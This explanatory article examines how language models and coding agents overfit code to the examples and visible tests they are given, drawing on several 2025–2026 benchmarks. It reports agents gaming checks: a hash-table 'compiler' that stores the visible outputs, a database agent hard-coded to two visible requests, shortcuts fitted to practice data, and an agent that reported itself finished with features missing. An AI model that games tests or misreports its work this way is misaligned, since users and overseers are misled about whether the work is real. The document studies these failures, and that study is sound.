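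A language model can replace both the restricted language and the hand-made ranking, since it tends to propose the kinds of programs that people write. Singhal and colleagues showed models 100 labelled examples, asked for up to five programs, and kept the one that made the fewest mistakes on 100 examples the model hadn't seen. With GPT-5-Thinking, a 2025 model with access to tools, the chosen program was right on every new input in 10 of 13 tasks, including recognising 100-digit primes. When the label depended on whether the number plus 47 was prime, accuracy dropped to 80.6 per cent. The new rule is only a few characters longer, so the model's familiarity with a rule probably matters as well as its length. Each task came with 200 random examples, far more than most people put in a prompt.

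### Reading examples as hints

When people are given examples, they usually assume that a helpful speaker chose them to communicate something, rather than picking them at random. Pu and colleagues built this kind of inference, which linguists study as part of pragmatics, into a system for programming by example.

They explain the idea with a small game. A segment is one or more neighbouring cells in a row of four, so there are ten possible segments. The speaker knows the segment and gives examples by saying whether a particular cell belongs to it. Suppose the speaker says that cell 2 belongs, and then that cell 3 does. Four segments fit: cells 2 and 3, cells 1 to 3, cells 2 to 4, and the whole row.

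A literal listener gives each of these segments a probability of one quarter. A pragmatic listener also considers which examples a helpful speaker would have chosen for each segment. Someone who meant the whole row could have started with the first cell, which leaves only four possible segments, whereas starting with the second leaves six. In the model, the speaker picks each example in proportion to how likely it makes a literal listener to guess the right segment. The probability that a speaker gives these two examples in this order is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 if they mean the two middle cells, and about 0.046 if they mean the whole row.

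Dividing each figure by the total for all four segments gives the pragmatic listener's probabilities. The segment with only the two middle cells gets 0.31, and the other three get between 0.19 and 0.28. The listener prefers it only slightly, but this agrees with the natural reading that the speaker pointed out the segment's two ends.

Pu and colleagues then tested the idea on 48 people, who used two simulated robots to reproduce patterns on a grid of 49 squares. They showed each robot a pattern by placing a few of its symbols as examples. One robot guessed literally and the other pragmatically. People needed on average 2.8 fewer symbols with the pragmatic robot, and 77 per cent found it easier to work with. Some wrote that they could just mark the corners of a pattern for the pragmatic robot, but also had to show the literal robot the empty squares outside it.

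Someone who reads the duration examples this way should avoid the worst solutions. The special case for "1d2h30m" fits that example but ignores the obvious reason the user included it, which is that they want days to work.

But pragmatic reasoning can also make code narrower. In the game, the listener favours the shortest segment because a speaker who meant a longer one would probably have shown more of it. By the same logic, a user who gives two durations without a day probably doesn't need days, but the request mentions days, which rules that out. For the Leeds sales file, the request doesn't specify whether an amount can be negative, as it would be for a refund. A colleague who cared about refunds and chose the file to illustrate the task would probably have picked one with a refund in it. If they just attached the first file in the folder, the lack of refunds isn't a hint that the code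 can ignore them.

Many users are closer to that second person. The user on the help forum began with several similar examples, and Gulwani concluded that a system can't rely on getting representative inputs in the first round. The people in the grid study had better conditions because their instructions told them to place symbols strategically, and they saw the robot's new guess after each one. Pu and colleagues also simulated a speaker who picks true examples at random, but they report results for that speaker only with the literal listener, so they don't show how badly a pragmatic listener does with randomly chosen examples.

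### Fake it, then triangulate

Programmers sometimes deliberately write code that fits a single example. In test-driven development, a programmer writes a small test that fails, makes it pass as quickly as possible and then cleans up the code. *Test-Driven Development* (Beck, 2002) allows almost anything in the second step, including returning a constant, a technique called "Fake It". A later chapter, *Green Bar Patterns*, gives the example of a function that reports the results of a test run. The first version returns the text "1 run, 0 failed", and the next replaces the 1 with a real count.

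Everyone involved knows that the constant is temporary. QWAN's *TDD Heuristics* (2021), a guide to test-driven development, describes such a fake as correct behaviour for a very limited scope and says the programmer generalises it later.

Beck's other technique, triangulation, uses a second example to prompt that step. To check whether two amounts of money are equal, he first tests that $5 equals $5. The fake version passes by always returning "true". He then adds a test that $5 does not equal $6, which the fake version fails, so he writes one that compares the two amounts.

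The second test rules out the constant, but it doesn't force anyone to write the comparison. This line, in the programming language Java, passes both tests as well:

```java
return dollar.amount != 6;
```

An equality check can pass a test that $5 equals $5 and still treat $5 and $7 as equal. Beck makes a similar point about multiplication, where returning a constant no longer works once the tests require both $5 × 2 = $10 and $5 × 3 = $15. A table containing just those two answers would still pass both tests.

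Beck avoids such code because his second rule is to eliminate duplication, and he counts a value that appears in both the test and the program as duplication. He therefore has to remove a stored 10 even though every test passes. The pressure to write general code comes from this rule and from a programmer who wants to follow it. Beck's *The Generalize Step In TDD* (2025) names generalising as a separate step in the method.

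He is also doubtful about triangulation. He uses it only when he can't see how to generalise, and asks why he should need another test as permission to write code he could have written anyway. For him, the second example helps him think about what should vary. But a programmer who only wants the tests to pass can add a special case for the second example, and another for the third.

Once the comparison works, Beck adds two items to his to-do list because the function doesn't yet handle a missing value or an object that isn't money.

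## What do language models do with the examples in a request?

Beck knows why he chose $5 and $6, so he can tell which parts of his example should vary. A language model has to work that out from the request, and its training encourages it to use almost anything there.

### Why examples carry so much weight

Language models start by learning to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, the model reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training then adjusts the model so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. The penalty for each token is

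$$-\ln p(\text{next token} \mid \text{all the text before it})$$

The penalty is about 1.61 if the model gave the right token a probability of 20 per cent, and about 0.22 if it gave 80 per cent. Using any detail earlier in the text that helps raise that probability from 20 to 80 per cent therefore lowers the penalty.

Suppose a training file opens with a test that "1h30m" should give 90, and the function comes further down. Without the test, the function might return a number, the text "90 minutes", or hours and minutes as a pair. The test makes a number far more likely. After training on enough files like this, the model learns that code near a test usually passes it.

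*Artificial or Just Artful?* (Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui, 2025) argues that this makes models highly sensitive to any hint in the prompt. That usually helps the user, who doesn't have to say that the answer should be a number. But the penalty is the same whether the user included a detail on purpose or by accident. The example that determines the output format also happens to contain no day, which may make code that leaves out days a little more likely.

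Pretraining does little to encourage a model to write a lookup table for a general problem, since programmers rarely write one. The model seems more likely to write a narrow rule that depends on an accidental feature of the example. A very good predictor might avoid even that, because knowing why people include examples also helps to predict the code that follows them. Later training changes the behaviour further, so the pretraining argument explains a tendency but not its strength in a finished model.

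### Showing models the tests

Ben Sghaier and his co-authors measured the effect of including tests in the prompt on BigCodeBench-Hard, the benchmark that supplied most of the failures in Sharifloo and colleagues' study. It has 148 Python tasks and 854 tests, nearly six per task. They gave five models each task's description in five ways: alone, with all the tests, with about half the tests, and with each of those two sets plus the sentence "You must NOT use them to write your code". A solution counted as correct only if it passed every test for its task, including any left out of the prompt.

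These are the percentages of tasks that each model solved at the first attempt:

| Model | No tests | Half the tests | Half, "do not use" | All tests | All, "do not use" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 24.3 | 41.2 | 40.5 | 50.7 | 50.0 |
| Phi-4 | 23.6 | 42.6 | 39.9 | 54.7 | 56.8 |
| OpenCoder | 17.6 | 29.7 | 31.1 | 37.8 | 38.5 |
| Ministral | 15.5 | 29.1 | 27.0 | 37.2 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.4 | 39.5 | 37.8 | 49.2 | 52.4 |

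Showing the models all the tests more than doubled each one's success rate. Rates ranged from 15.5 to 24.4 per cent without the tests and from 37.2 to 54.7 per cent with them. Each model also solved more tasks in one attempt with the tests than in five attempts without them, which suggests that the tests supplied information the models lacked.

Telling the models not to use the tests removed almost none of the gain, and four of the five did slightly better with the prohibition. Ben Sghaier and colleagues conclude that the models disregard the instruction. That may be too harsh, because it's unclear what obeying would look like. If a test reveals the exact error message that a function must produce, a programmer who has read it can't easily ignore it.

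The prohibition did affect how some models wrote their code. When the prompt included half the tests, Phi-4's solutions differed from the ones it wrote without tests by an average of 39 added or deleted lines. Adding the prohibition reduced that average to 16. It had no detectable effect on GPT-5-nano's code. All five models are small by 2026 standards, and larger ones might follow the prohibition more closely.

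### Why a higher pass rate doesn't show narrowing

When all the tests are in the prompt, there are no held-out cases to distinguish a general program from a lookup table. Passing more of those tests therefore doesn't show that a model has written narrower code.

There is also a legitimate reason for the gain. A model that finds a detail in a test that the description left out, such as the column names in the CSV tasks, has learned what the user wanted. Ben Sghaier and colleagues say these tests are often more precise than the descriptions, and say they did not observe models overfitting to weak tests.

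When the models saw half the tests, they solved 12 to 19 percentage points more of the tasks than when they saw none. A table of the visible answers would fail the hidden half, so the gain must have come from code that also worked on inputs the models hadn't seen. They still solved 8 to 12 points fewer than when they saw all the tests. The hidden half may have contained requirements that nobody could have guessed, or the code may have been fitted too closely to the visible half. The published scores combine both halves, so they can't be used to separate these explanations.

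Some code also got worse when the models could see all the tests. Each model failed 32 to 49 individual tests that it had passed without seeing them, though it passed 213 to 230 that it had previously failed.

*Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) scores code only on inputs the model was not shown. On MBPP+, a set of short Python problems, Qwen3.5 passed 66.2 per cent with only a description, 68.6 per cent with example inputs added, and 76.1 per cent when the examples also included the correct outputs. Correct outputs helped all five models in the study on this set, so what the models learned from the examples carried over to other inputs.

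The benefit of including examples depends on the kind of task. None of the five models showed a clear gain on LiveCodeBench, which uses programming-contest problems. Those problems usually define their inputs and outputs in detail, while an MBPP description is often a single sentence, so an example adds more information in MBPP.

Examples can even stop a model from using a method that works. *FindStatBench* (2026) tests models on functions from combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. One function takes a sum, such as 4 + 2 + 1, and counts how many of its parts are at least 1, at least 2, and so on, which gives the conjugate, 3 + 2 + 1 + 1. With no examples, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters wrote the standard method for computing this. With five examples, it tried to infer a rule from them and failed.

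In a sample of 199 tasks, adding five examples to the prompt raised the model's score from 50.4 to 58.2 per cent on functions that return a number. On functions that turn one object into another, the score fell from 70.8 to 43.5 per cent, and three well-known functions accounted for the whole drop. The new code didn't reproduce even the five examples in the prompt, so the drop wasn't due to overfitting.

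### Four ways the code changed

Ben Sghaier and colleagues also read the solutions to more than 30 of their tasks, choosing tasks where the code had changed a lot between prompts. They describe four patterns but can't say how common each one is in general.

The most common pattern was refinement, where the model adjusts its code to match the behaviour the tests imply. One task asked for a program that extracts data from "a given URL or local file". Without tests, every model assumed that a local file would be given as an ordinary path, such as `/home/ana/page.html`. The tests used file URLs, such as `file:///home/ana/page.html`, and after seeing them the models wrote code that handled only that form.

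This counts as a success in the pass rate, but a user with an ordinary path would now have trouble. The tests led the model to replace one narrow rule with another, though a sensible reading of "local file" covers both forms.

In a second group of solutions, the programs contained pieces of the tests. OpenCoder had to write code that processes a dictionary of countries and raises an error if the data is missing. Its code did this correctly when the prompt included half the tests. When the prompt included all of them, OpenCoder wrote a line that substitutes an empty dictionary for missing data, so the error never occurred. One of the additional tests contained an empty dictionary. Ben Sghaier and colleagues call this hard-coding, although the code stores no answers and failed the test suite in the prompt.

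Another pattern is called "quick and dirty" programming. Phi-4 solved one CSV task correctly both with and without tests. Without tests, it divided the work among four small functions, but with them it wrote one long block with at most one helper function. The long block is harder to reuse or maintain, but it is less general only if it handles fewer inputs.

On easy tasks, such as simulating dice rolls or listing the subsets of a set, the models wrote nearly the same code whether or not they saw tests, probably because there was little uncertainty for the tests to remove.

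### Two visible cases and a long specification

The BigCodeBench tasks are short, and their tests cover most of what the descriptions specify. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied bigger requests, where the visible cases cover only a small part of what is required. They asked coding agents to build other agents, meaning programs that combine a language model with tools to do one recurring job, such as translating scientific papers.

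Ten of the 25 commissions are Creation tasks, in which the coding agent starts with an empty folder and a written requirement. Another ten are Editing tasks, in which it adds features to an existing product, such as the coding assistant Aider. The other five are Optimization tasks, in which it tries to raise the score of an agent that already works.

Each Creation and Editing task has two visible cases and six held-out ones. The held-out cases test things that are in the written requirement but may be missing from the visible cases. In one visible case for the paper translator, it must translate a document that mixes normal and scanned pages into Chinese. In a held-out case, it must translate a two-column paper into Japanese, and a paragraph in that paper continues from one page to the next. The coding agent can submit its work several times and receives scores and comments on the visible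 cases only.

A language model grades each result from 0 to 100 using criteria taken from the requirement. If the finished agent crashes, runs out of time or produces no readable output, an automatic check gives it zero.

Five models worked on the tasks through OpenAI's Codex software. Their 50 attempts at the Creation tasks averaged 11.2 on the held-out cases, and 20 scored zero. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best average, 19.1. On the Editing tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 tied for the best average, 31.6.

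The eleven Creation attempts that finished development with a visible score of at least 90 averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases, slightly worse than the average for all 50 attempts. A customer who saw a visible score of 90 would have learned almost nothing about how well the agent would do on the rest of the job.

### The agent that knew two databases

One of those eleven attempts contained the most obvious hard-coding in the study. The model Qwen3.6 had to build an agent that answers business questions about a database, but it delivered a 2,073-line script that never called a language model. The script looked for phrases from the two visible requests. It treated a request as the commerce case if it found "recognized net sales" or "decline by market", and as the adoption case if it found "adoption" or "active_organization". It then ran database queries written for that case, with the dates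 already filled in.

Over ten rounds of feedback, the average visible score rose from 38 to 99 and ended at 96. The comments in the last round pointed out that the report page switched between two fixed panels instead of deriving its contents from the data. The grader still gave that case 92 out of 100.

The six held-out requests asked for different analyses of other databases. Five stopped after a hundredth of a second with the message "Unknown case type: None". The sixth ran a query, which failed because the database had no table called `organizations`. All six scored zero, but the errors made the failures easy to notice.

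Wang and colleagues also found code fitted to the visible cases in the other two groups, in 13 of the 33 Editing attempts that delivered anything and in 14 of the 25 Optimization attempts. An AI system proposed a label for each attempt from its records, and the researchers reviewed the labels. The category includes more than lookup tables, as the attempts on PinchBench show.

PinchBench is a set of office tasks, such as summarising meetings and analysing spreadsheets. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried to improve their agents by adding instructions for the kinds of task they could see and choosing among them by keyword. Scores on the visible tasks rose by 8.1 and 59.4 points respectively, while scores on the held-out tasks fell by 15.2 and 15.1. The requirement prohibited hard-coding the visible cases. Instructions for a category of task don't quite break that rule, but here they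 made the agents worse at other tasks.

They even lowered some scores within the visible set. According to DeepSeek-V4-Flash's output, its chosen version raised the visible average from 72.8 to 76.5, but the score for a meeting summary dropped from 97 to 0 and the score for a spreadsheet task from 99 to 5. The benchmark's selection rule kept that version because its average was higher.

Over all 25 Optimization attempts, the average gain was 13.1 points on visible cases and 1.8 on held-out ones. A difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap, since both sets came from the same pool. Luck explains some of it, because the procedure keeps whichever of up to five versions scores best on the visible cases, and in 19 attempts that version solved at most one more case than the runner-up.

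Feedback on visible cases can also lead to a general repair. In a web research task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first version of the agent scored zero on all 50 visible questions. It traced the fault to a missing authorisation header, which every request to the model and search service had to include, then restored the header and improved the research instructions. The revised agent scored 46 on the held-out questions, compared with 18 for the starting agent. Every question needed the header, so the repair also applied to the held-out ones.

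### Crashes, timeouts and missing features

Overfitting isn't the only reason for the low scores. Wang and colleagues traced 270 runs of the Creation agents on held-out cases, and 157 of them failed the automatic check:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Graded by the model | 113 |
| Stopped with an error | 139 |
| Reached the ten-minute limit | 15 |
| Other automatic failure | 3 |

Nearly half of the failures happened within a second of the start. Typical causes were trouble reading the input and trying to install software in a folder that was read-only under the rules. Many others happened later, when the agent checked its own output, rejected it and reported the failure.

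There is no clear line between a crash and overfitting. All six of the database agent's failures count as errors, though they plainly came from overfitting to the two visible cases. An agent that can't read a request may have code fitted to the visible requests, or it may just have a bug. The figure of 157 therefore shows neither how often overfitting happened nor that crashes were a separate problem.

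To check whether time was the obstacle, Wang and colleagues rebuilt the ten Creation tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, allowed 25 minutes per case and changed the requirement so that the agent had to record its steps. No run reached the new limit. The average score was 70.3 on visible cases and 31.5 on held-out ones, and a third of the held-out runs still produced no valid result. A theorem-proving agent dropped from 100 to 16.7, but one that answers questions about documents dropped only from 98.8 to 81.2, so some agents built from two cases do work on others.

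In the Editing tasks, unfinished work was more common than code fitted to the examples. In 28 of the 33 deliveries, a requested feature was missing, never called or only partly implemented. One addition to OpenWiki, a tool that writes documentation for software, left four of five required kinds of output empty on every held-out case and still reported that it was finished. A silent failure like this doesn't necessarily have anything to do with the examples.

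In eight of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ten Editing attempts, the coding agent received comments that named a broken requirement, and all eight delivered programs still broke that requirement on held-out cases. These programs weren't overfitted to the visible cases in that respect, because they failed those too. The coding agent knew about the problem but didn't manage to fix it.

The scores are somewhat uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under test, also graded the Creation tasks, and because each model attempted each task only once in the main comparison. When Wang and colleagues repeated some builds, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 on the same Editing task. But the large gap between visible and held-out cases appeared again. Two of GPT-5.6 Sol's three builds of the database agent scored 99 on the visible cases, then 11.0 and 6.5 on the held-out ones.

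### Does adding more cases help?

Showing more cases is the obvious remedy when two leave so much unspecified. Wang and colleagues tried zero, one, two and four visible cases on two Creation tasks, translating scientific papers and turning documents into editable slides. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash built each agent three times per condition, and every agent was tested on the same four held-out cases.

With no visible cases, the translators all scored zero and the slide makers averaged 4.2. With two cases, the translators' average rose to 34.3 and the slide makers' to 33.5. With four, the translators' average barely changed, at 33.2, but the slide makers' fell to 15.2.

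The improvement from zero to two examples is large enough to take seriously, but it may not come from the examples alone. The coding agent receives feedback only on visible cases, so an agent with no visible cases also gets no official test run while building its program. Part of the benefit could come from learning, through a test run, that the program doesn't start.

The results for four cases are much less certain because each average comes from only three builds. The translators' scores with four cases had a standard deviation of 28.8, about what scores of 0, 50 and 50 would give. The drop for the slide makers could also be chance. These results don't show that four cases are worse than two, or that more cases never help. The extra cases may just have repeated what the first two covered.

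In another experiment on the same two tasks, the coding agent had two visible cases and extra advice. One version of the advice was to invent its own varied test cases and not work only from the two it had. With that advice, the translators' average rose from 39.2 to 48.9, which is within the normal variation between builds, and the slide makers' average barely changed, from 29.6 to 31.2.

The other version prescribed a design. For the slide makers, it included a sentence requiring the program to work for new documents "rather than matching the two public examples". Their average fell to 7.4. That sentence is unlikely to have caused the drop, since the prescribed design was long and elaborate, but it clearly wasn't enough to make the agents solve the general problem.

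### Choosing between attempts by their visible scores

A program's score on the visible cases can be far too high and still help someone choose between programs. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) tested this on engineering tasks that give an AI agent between 4 and 18 hours, such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft. Fourteen models made eight attempts at each of 26 tasks. For 21 of the tasks, the researchers could score the finished work on visible and hidden cases with the same formula. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is the estimated best possible result.

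A randomly chosen attempt averaged 25.8 on the hidden cases. Choosing the attempt with the best visible score raised this to 32.2. Choosing the attempt with the best hidden score would have raised it to 38.0, so choosing by visible score gave about half of the possible gain.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the Creation results in AgentSWE, where high visible scores were no guide at all, because the comparisons are different. The eleven high-scoring Creation attempts came from various models and tasks, and some tasks may have easier visible cases. Cole and colleagues compared attempts by the same model at the same task, and many of their tasks had more than two visible cases.

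The visible scores were still too high, by 18 points on average. The size of the error depended on how the visible cases related to the hidden ones, while the benefit of choosing by visible score hardly changed:

| Visible cases | Visible minus hidden score | Gain from choosing by visible score |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn in the same way as the hidden ones | 10.6 | 6.3 |
| Supplied with their answers | 20.9 | 6.6 |
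| Different from the hidden ones by design | 23.8 | 6.3 |

Cole and colleagues warn that a gap like this isn't evidence of overfitting by itself, because the hidden cases may just be harder. They could check this on a task about designing concrete buildings by comparing the agents' gap with that of the best-known designs. The agents' gap was larger by 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, but about half of the excess was linked to the size of the buildings, which counts for more in the hidden set.

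In one software task, agents had to speed up MicroPython, a version of Python for small devices. GPT-6.1 Sol added shortcuts for individual practice programs instead of improving the part that runs every program, and measured its progress only on the practice programs. When working on a database, Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, added shortcuts that depended on quirks of the practice data. Of 896 attempts at the software tasks, 134 passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden workloads.

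Argon had the largest gap of the fourteen models, at 35 points, while the others ranged from 10 to 22. In one task, it wrote code to turn engineering drawings into three-dimensional parts. Its best attempt reproduced both example parts perfectly. On similar hidden parts, that attempt scored 0.14 out of 1 for a flange and 0 for a bracket, because it missed details that the examples didn't contain.

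Choosing the attempt with the best visible score doesn't help when every attempt fits the visible cases perfectly, as happened in a task about detecting worn bearings. On the three tasks that involved reconstructing parts, Argon's attempt with the best visible score did no better than a random one.

The models also underestimated the problem. Cole and colleagues gave each model the record of its own attempt and asked it to predict both scores. On average, the models predicted that the hidden score would be 5.5 points below the visible one, less than a third of the real difference. In about half of the attempts, the model had noted that its work might not generalise, but the predictions for those attempts were just as optimistic.

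More checking on the same cases didn't help either. Cole and colleagues gave finished work on two tasks back to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol for another hour. In half of the runs, the models were also told to test each change on the visible cases and keep the original if nothing did better. These runs returned the original unchanged 18 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for the others, but their average hidden score was no higher. Across both groups, 92 runs made the work worse, and in 80 of those the visible score had stayed the same or gone up.

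## What happens when an agent revises its code against the same visible tests?

A coding agent usually writes a program, runs the visible tests, reads which ones failed, changes the code and runs the tests again. Many systems also keep whichever version has passed the most visible tests so far and build the next one on it.

Revising code against the same visible tests works well for ordinary bugs, because a failing test often points to the faulty line. But every decision in the revision loop depends on the score on those tests, which is the same whether a repair handles a whole class of inputs or only the one in the test.

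### How a special case wins

Suppose the user of the duration function gives four examples: "1h30m", "2h15m", "1d2h30m" and "2d". The agent starts with `search`, which ignores days and so passes two of the four. The test report shows that "1d2h30m" should give 1590 but gave 150, and that "2d" should give 2880 but gave 0.

The agent tries two repairs. One adds these lines at the top of `search`:

```python
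    if text == "1d2h30m": return 1590
    if text == "2d": return 2880
```

The other replaces `search` with a pattern that reads days, hours and minutes in order, as `parse` does, but mistakenly makes the hours compulsory. It gets "1d2h30m" right and rejects "2d". Here is how the versions do on the four examples and on four held-out cases, "12h30m", "45m", "3d20h" and "1d3h":

| Version | Visible cases passed | Held-out cases passed |
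|---|---|---|
| `search` | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| `search` with two special cases | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| New pattern, hours compulsory | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

A loop that keeps the highest-scoring version picks the one with the special cases, then stops because no visible test fails. The new pattern passed three of the four tests and needed only one more change, making the hours optional, to read every duration correctly. Its score doesn't show how close the pattern was to working, so the loop has no basis for choosing it.

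If there were more visible tests and the agent kept revising, the special cases would probably stay. Deleting one lowers the visible score unless the agent replaces it with a working general rule in the same step.

### Program repair before language models

Researchers ran into this problem well before language models could write code. GenProg, a tool for repairing C programs, started with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program failed. It deleted statements or copied them from elsewhere in the program, favoured the variants that passed more tests, and stopped when one passed them all. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs.

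In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches and found correct ones for only 2 of the 105 bugs. For 37 of the 55 supposedly fixed bugs, no patch produced the right output on the visible tests. Some of the test scripts only checked that the program finished without reporting an error.

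Of the 110 patches that did produce the right output, 104 amounted to a single deletion of functionality. If a feature misbehaves in one test and no other test uses it, removing the feature is an easy way to pass. Qi and colleagues then built a tool called Kali that could only remove functionality. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 bugs, compared with 18 for GenProg. It found correct patches for 3 bugs.

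They also reran GenProg with extra tests that exposed its bad patches. It then produced no patches, so the extra tests blocked wrong repairs without helping it find correct ones.

Later that year, Smith, Barr and colleagues tested GenProg and a similar tool on 998 faulty programs from an introductory programming course (*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*). They repaired each program using visible tests and checked the patch with held-out ones. The median patch passed every visible test but only 75 per cent of the held-out tests. Patches were better when the tools had more of the visible tests. But when a program already passed most of its tests, a repair was more likely to break something than to fix it.

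The students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, and the tools did no worse than the students. The students had never seen the tests. The course's system told them only how many they had passed, which was apparently enough for them to overfit.

*The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) argues that better tools can't eliminate overfitting, because without a full specification, tests only partly define correct behavior. GenProg had no specification, so its results show what happens when tests are the only guide. A coding agent can also read the request, so in principle it could use the tests only to check its work.

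### Gaps grow with the size of the program

SpecBench lets agents revise their code against the same visible tests. It has 30 tasks, each with visible tests of single features and hidden tests that combine those features. Zhao and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source coding tool OpenCode with several other models.

Each agent ran inside one of three loops. Linear always continues from the latest version of the code. Autoresearch also follows a single chain but keeps the best version so far. AIDE grows a tree of versions, usually returning to the one with the best visible score, but it can also start a new draft.

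The models passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code had gaps of about 43 to 48 percentage points between visible and hidden scores with all three loops. Codex did best on the hidden tests with AIDE and had its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode did worst with AIDE. Running a loop longer didn't close the gap, and the largest gaps often grew.

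Zhao and colleagues compared the gap with the length of each task's reference program. They looked at the 90th percentile, the value that only one run in ten exceeds, and found that it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length:

$$\Delta_{90}(10L) \approx \Delta_{90}(L) + 27$$

L is the number of lines in the reference program, so going from a task of 5,000 lines to one of 50,000 would add about 27 points to the gap in a bad run. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

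Length accounts for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so the trend is a poor guide to any particular task.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that features can interact in many more ways in larger programs. Ten features form 45 pairs, and fifty form 1,225. The benchmark's design may add to the effect. Tasks under 10,000 lines average 53 visible tests and tasks over 25,000 lines average 54, although the reference programs in the second group are about nine times as long. Each visible test in the larger tasks therefore has far more code to cover, so a team that added tests as its program grew might see a smaller increase.

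### The compiler that stored its answers

One of these runs produced the lookup table that passed for a compiler. A compiler translates a program, in this case one written in the language C, into instructions that a computer can execute. The task has 46 visible test programs and 299 hidden tests.

Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a C compiler already on the machine, and recorded what each one printed. It then wrote a 2,900-line table that stored each output under a hash, a short code computed from the program's text to identify it. Given a program, the "compiler" computes the hash, finds the stored output and produces instructions that print it. The "compiler" scored 97 per cent on the visible tests and 0 per cent on the hidden ones.

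Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines. It scored 53 per cent on the visible tests and 43 per cent on the hidden ones, so most of what it could do carried over to new programs. AIDE chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests, at 97 per cent.

Raising the real compiler's score to 97 per cent would have taken many separate repairs, each adding a few points, whereas the table added 44 points at once. Zhao and colleagues class the table as a deliberate exploit and say that such exploits are rare. AIDE compared only the two scores, so it would have chosen the table even if the agent had produced it by accident.

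### A database made of separate parts

A more common failure involves no stored answers. In the task to build an SQL database, agents often wrote a separate piece of code for each feature, such as joining tables or grouping results. Each piece passed its own visible tests. The trouble starts with a query like this one, which lists the departments with more than ten employees:

```sql
SELECT d.name, COUNT(*)
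FROM employees e JOIN departments d ON e.dept_id = d.id
GROUP BY d.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 10;
```

In the program that Zhao and colleagues describe, the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join, such as the department's name, because the program's parts had no shared record of which columns existed. The program scored 100 per cent on the visible tests and 35 per cent on the hidden ones. This task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth about nine percentage points.

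If a visible test of grouping fails, the easiest repair is in the grouping code. No visible test checks whether grouping and joining work together, so only the written specification gives the agent a reason to build the shared record. Zhao and colleagues don't regard this case as deliberate.

### A compiler that accepts invalid programs

A strong set of tests can still leave out a whole kind of input. Zhao and colleagues also ran their compiler tests on Claude's C Compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written for a different project. It passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap for the agents that AIDE guided on this task was 55 points. Some of those agents' programs had no gap, but only because they didn't work and failed both sets.

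Almost all of the compiler's 14.5-point gap came from programs that it should have rejected. It compiled one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two, one that declares the same variable twice, and one that assigns the text "hello" to a variable meant for a number. GCC rejects all three. A programmer who makes one of these mistakes with Claude's compiler gets no error message.

Zhao and colleagues write that the compiler was developed under continuous human supervision, entirely against GCC's "torture" tests, a large collection of difficult programs. Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, gives a different account in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. He writes that 16 agents worked in parallel without active human intervention, using several test suites and trying to compile real software, including the database SQLite and the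 Linux kernel. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests because he found that Claude would solve the wrong problem unless the tests were nearly perfect.

For the kernel, he compiled a random selection of its files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel didn't work, the fault was in one of the files Claude's compiler had compiled. This gave the agents many realistic inputs, far more varied than 46 small tests. But working software consists of valid programs, so compiling more of it would teach the agents little about rejecting invalid ones.

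Whether the compiler falls short of its specification is debatable. Carlini asked for compatibility with GCC, which arguably includes rejecting code that GCC rejects, but someone who only wants to build existing software would never notice the difference.

The project also shows why repeated testing is still worth doing. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini set up automatic checks to block any change that broke existing code. A fixed set of visible tests is well suited to catching these breakages.

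### Do richer visible tests help?

If agents neglect combinations of features because no visible test contains one, adding such tests should help. Zhao and colleagues first added visible tests that combine features, then added more that were about as difficult as the hidden tests. The hidden tests stayed the same throughout.

In this trial, adding combinations reduced the gap on the SQL task from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler task. Zhao and colleagues think the compiler gap grew because the larger set of tests imposed conflicting requirements on code whose parts depend heavily on one another. On several other tasks, the gap hardly changed.

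Cole and colleagues' warning that hidden cases may just be harder applies here too. An agent that honestly tries to write the full program but isn't good enough at combining features will also have a gap. The reference programs don't prove that a particular model could reach a full score. Weaker models had larger gaps even though their visible scores were about as high, which is what limited ability would produce. Limited ability could also explain the tasks where extra tests made no difference, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the feature combinations in those tasks were simply difficult.

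The SQL task is the best evidence that limited ability doesn't fully explain the gap. The gap fell by 26 points once the agent could see what kind of query it had to handle, so it could probably have written much of that code from the start. This is uncertain, because harder visible tests might also shrink the gap by lowering the visible score.

The gap therefore mixes two problems, a lack of feedback and a lack of ability. When a program passes every visible test but fails in use, the user can't tell which problem caused the failure, but the two need different remedies. More varied tests can help an agent that lacked feedback. If the agent lacks the ability, the user needs to give it a smaller task or use a better model.

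GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 date from December 2025 and February 2026, and stronger models have since replaced them. Current models probably have smaller gaps, because stronger models did in this study. But all fourteen models that Cole and colleagues tested had gaps, including much newer ones, so the gaps are unlikely to have disappeared.

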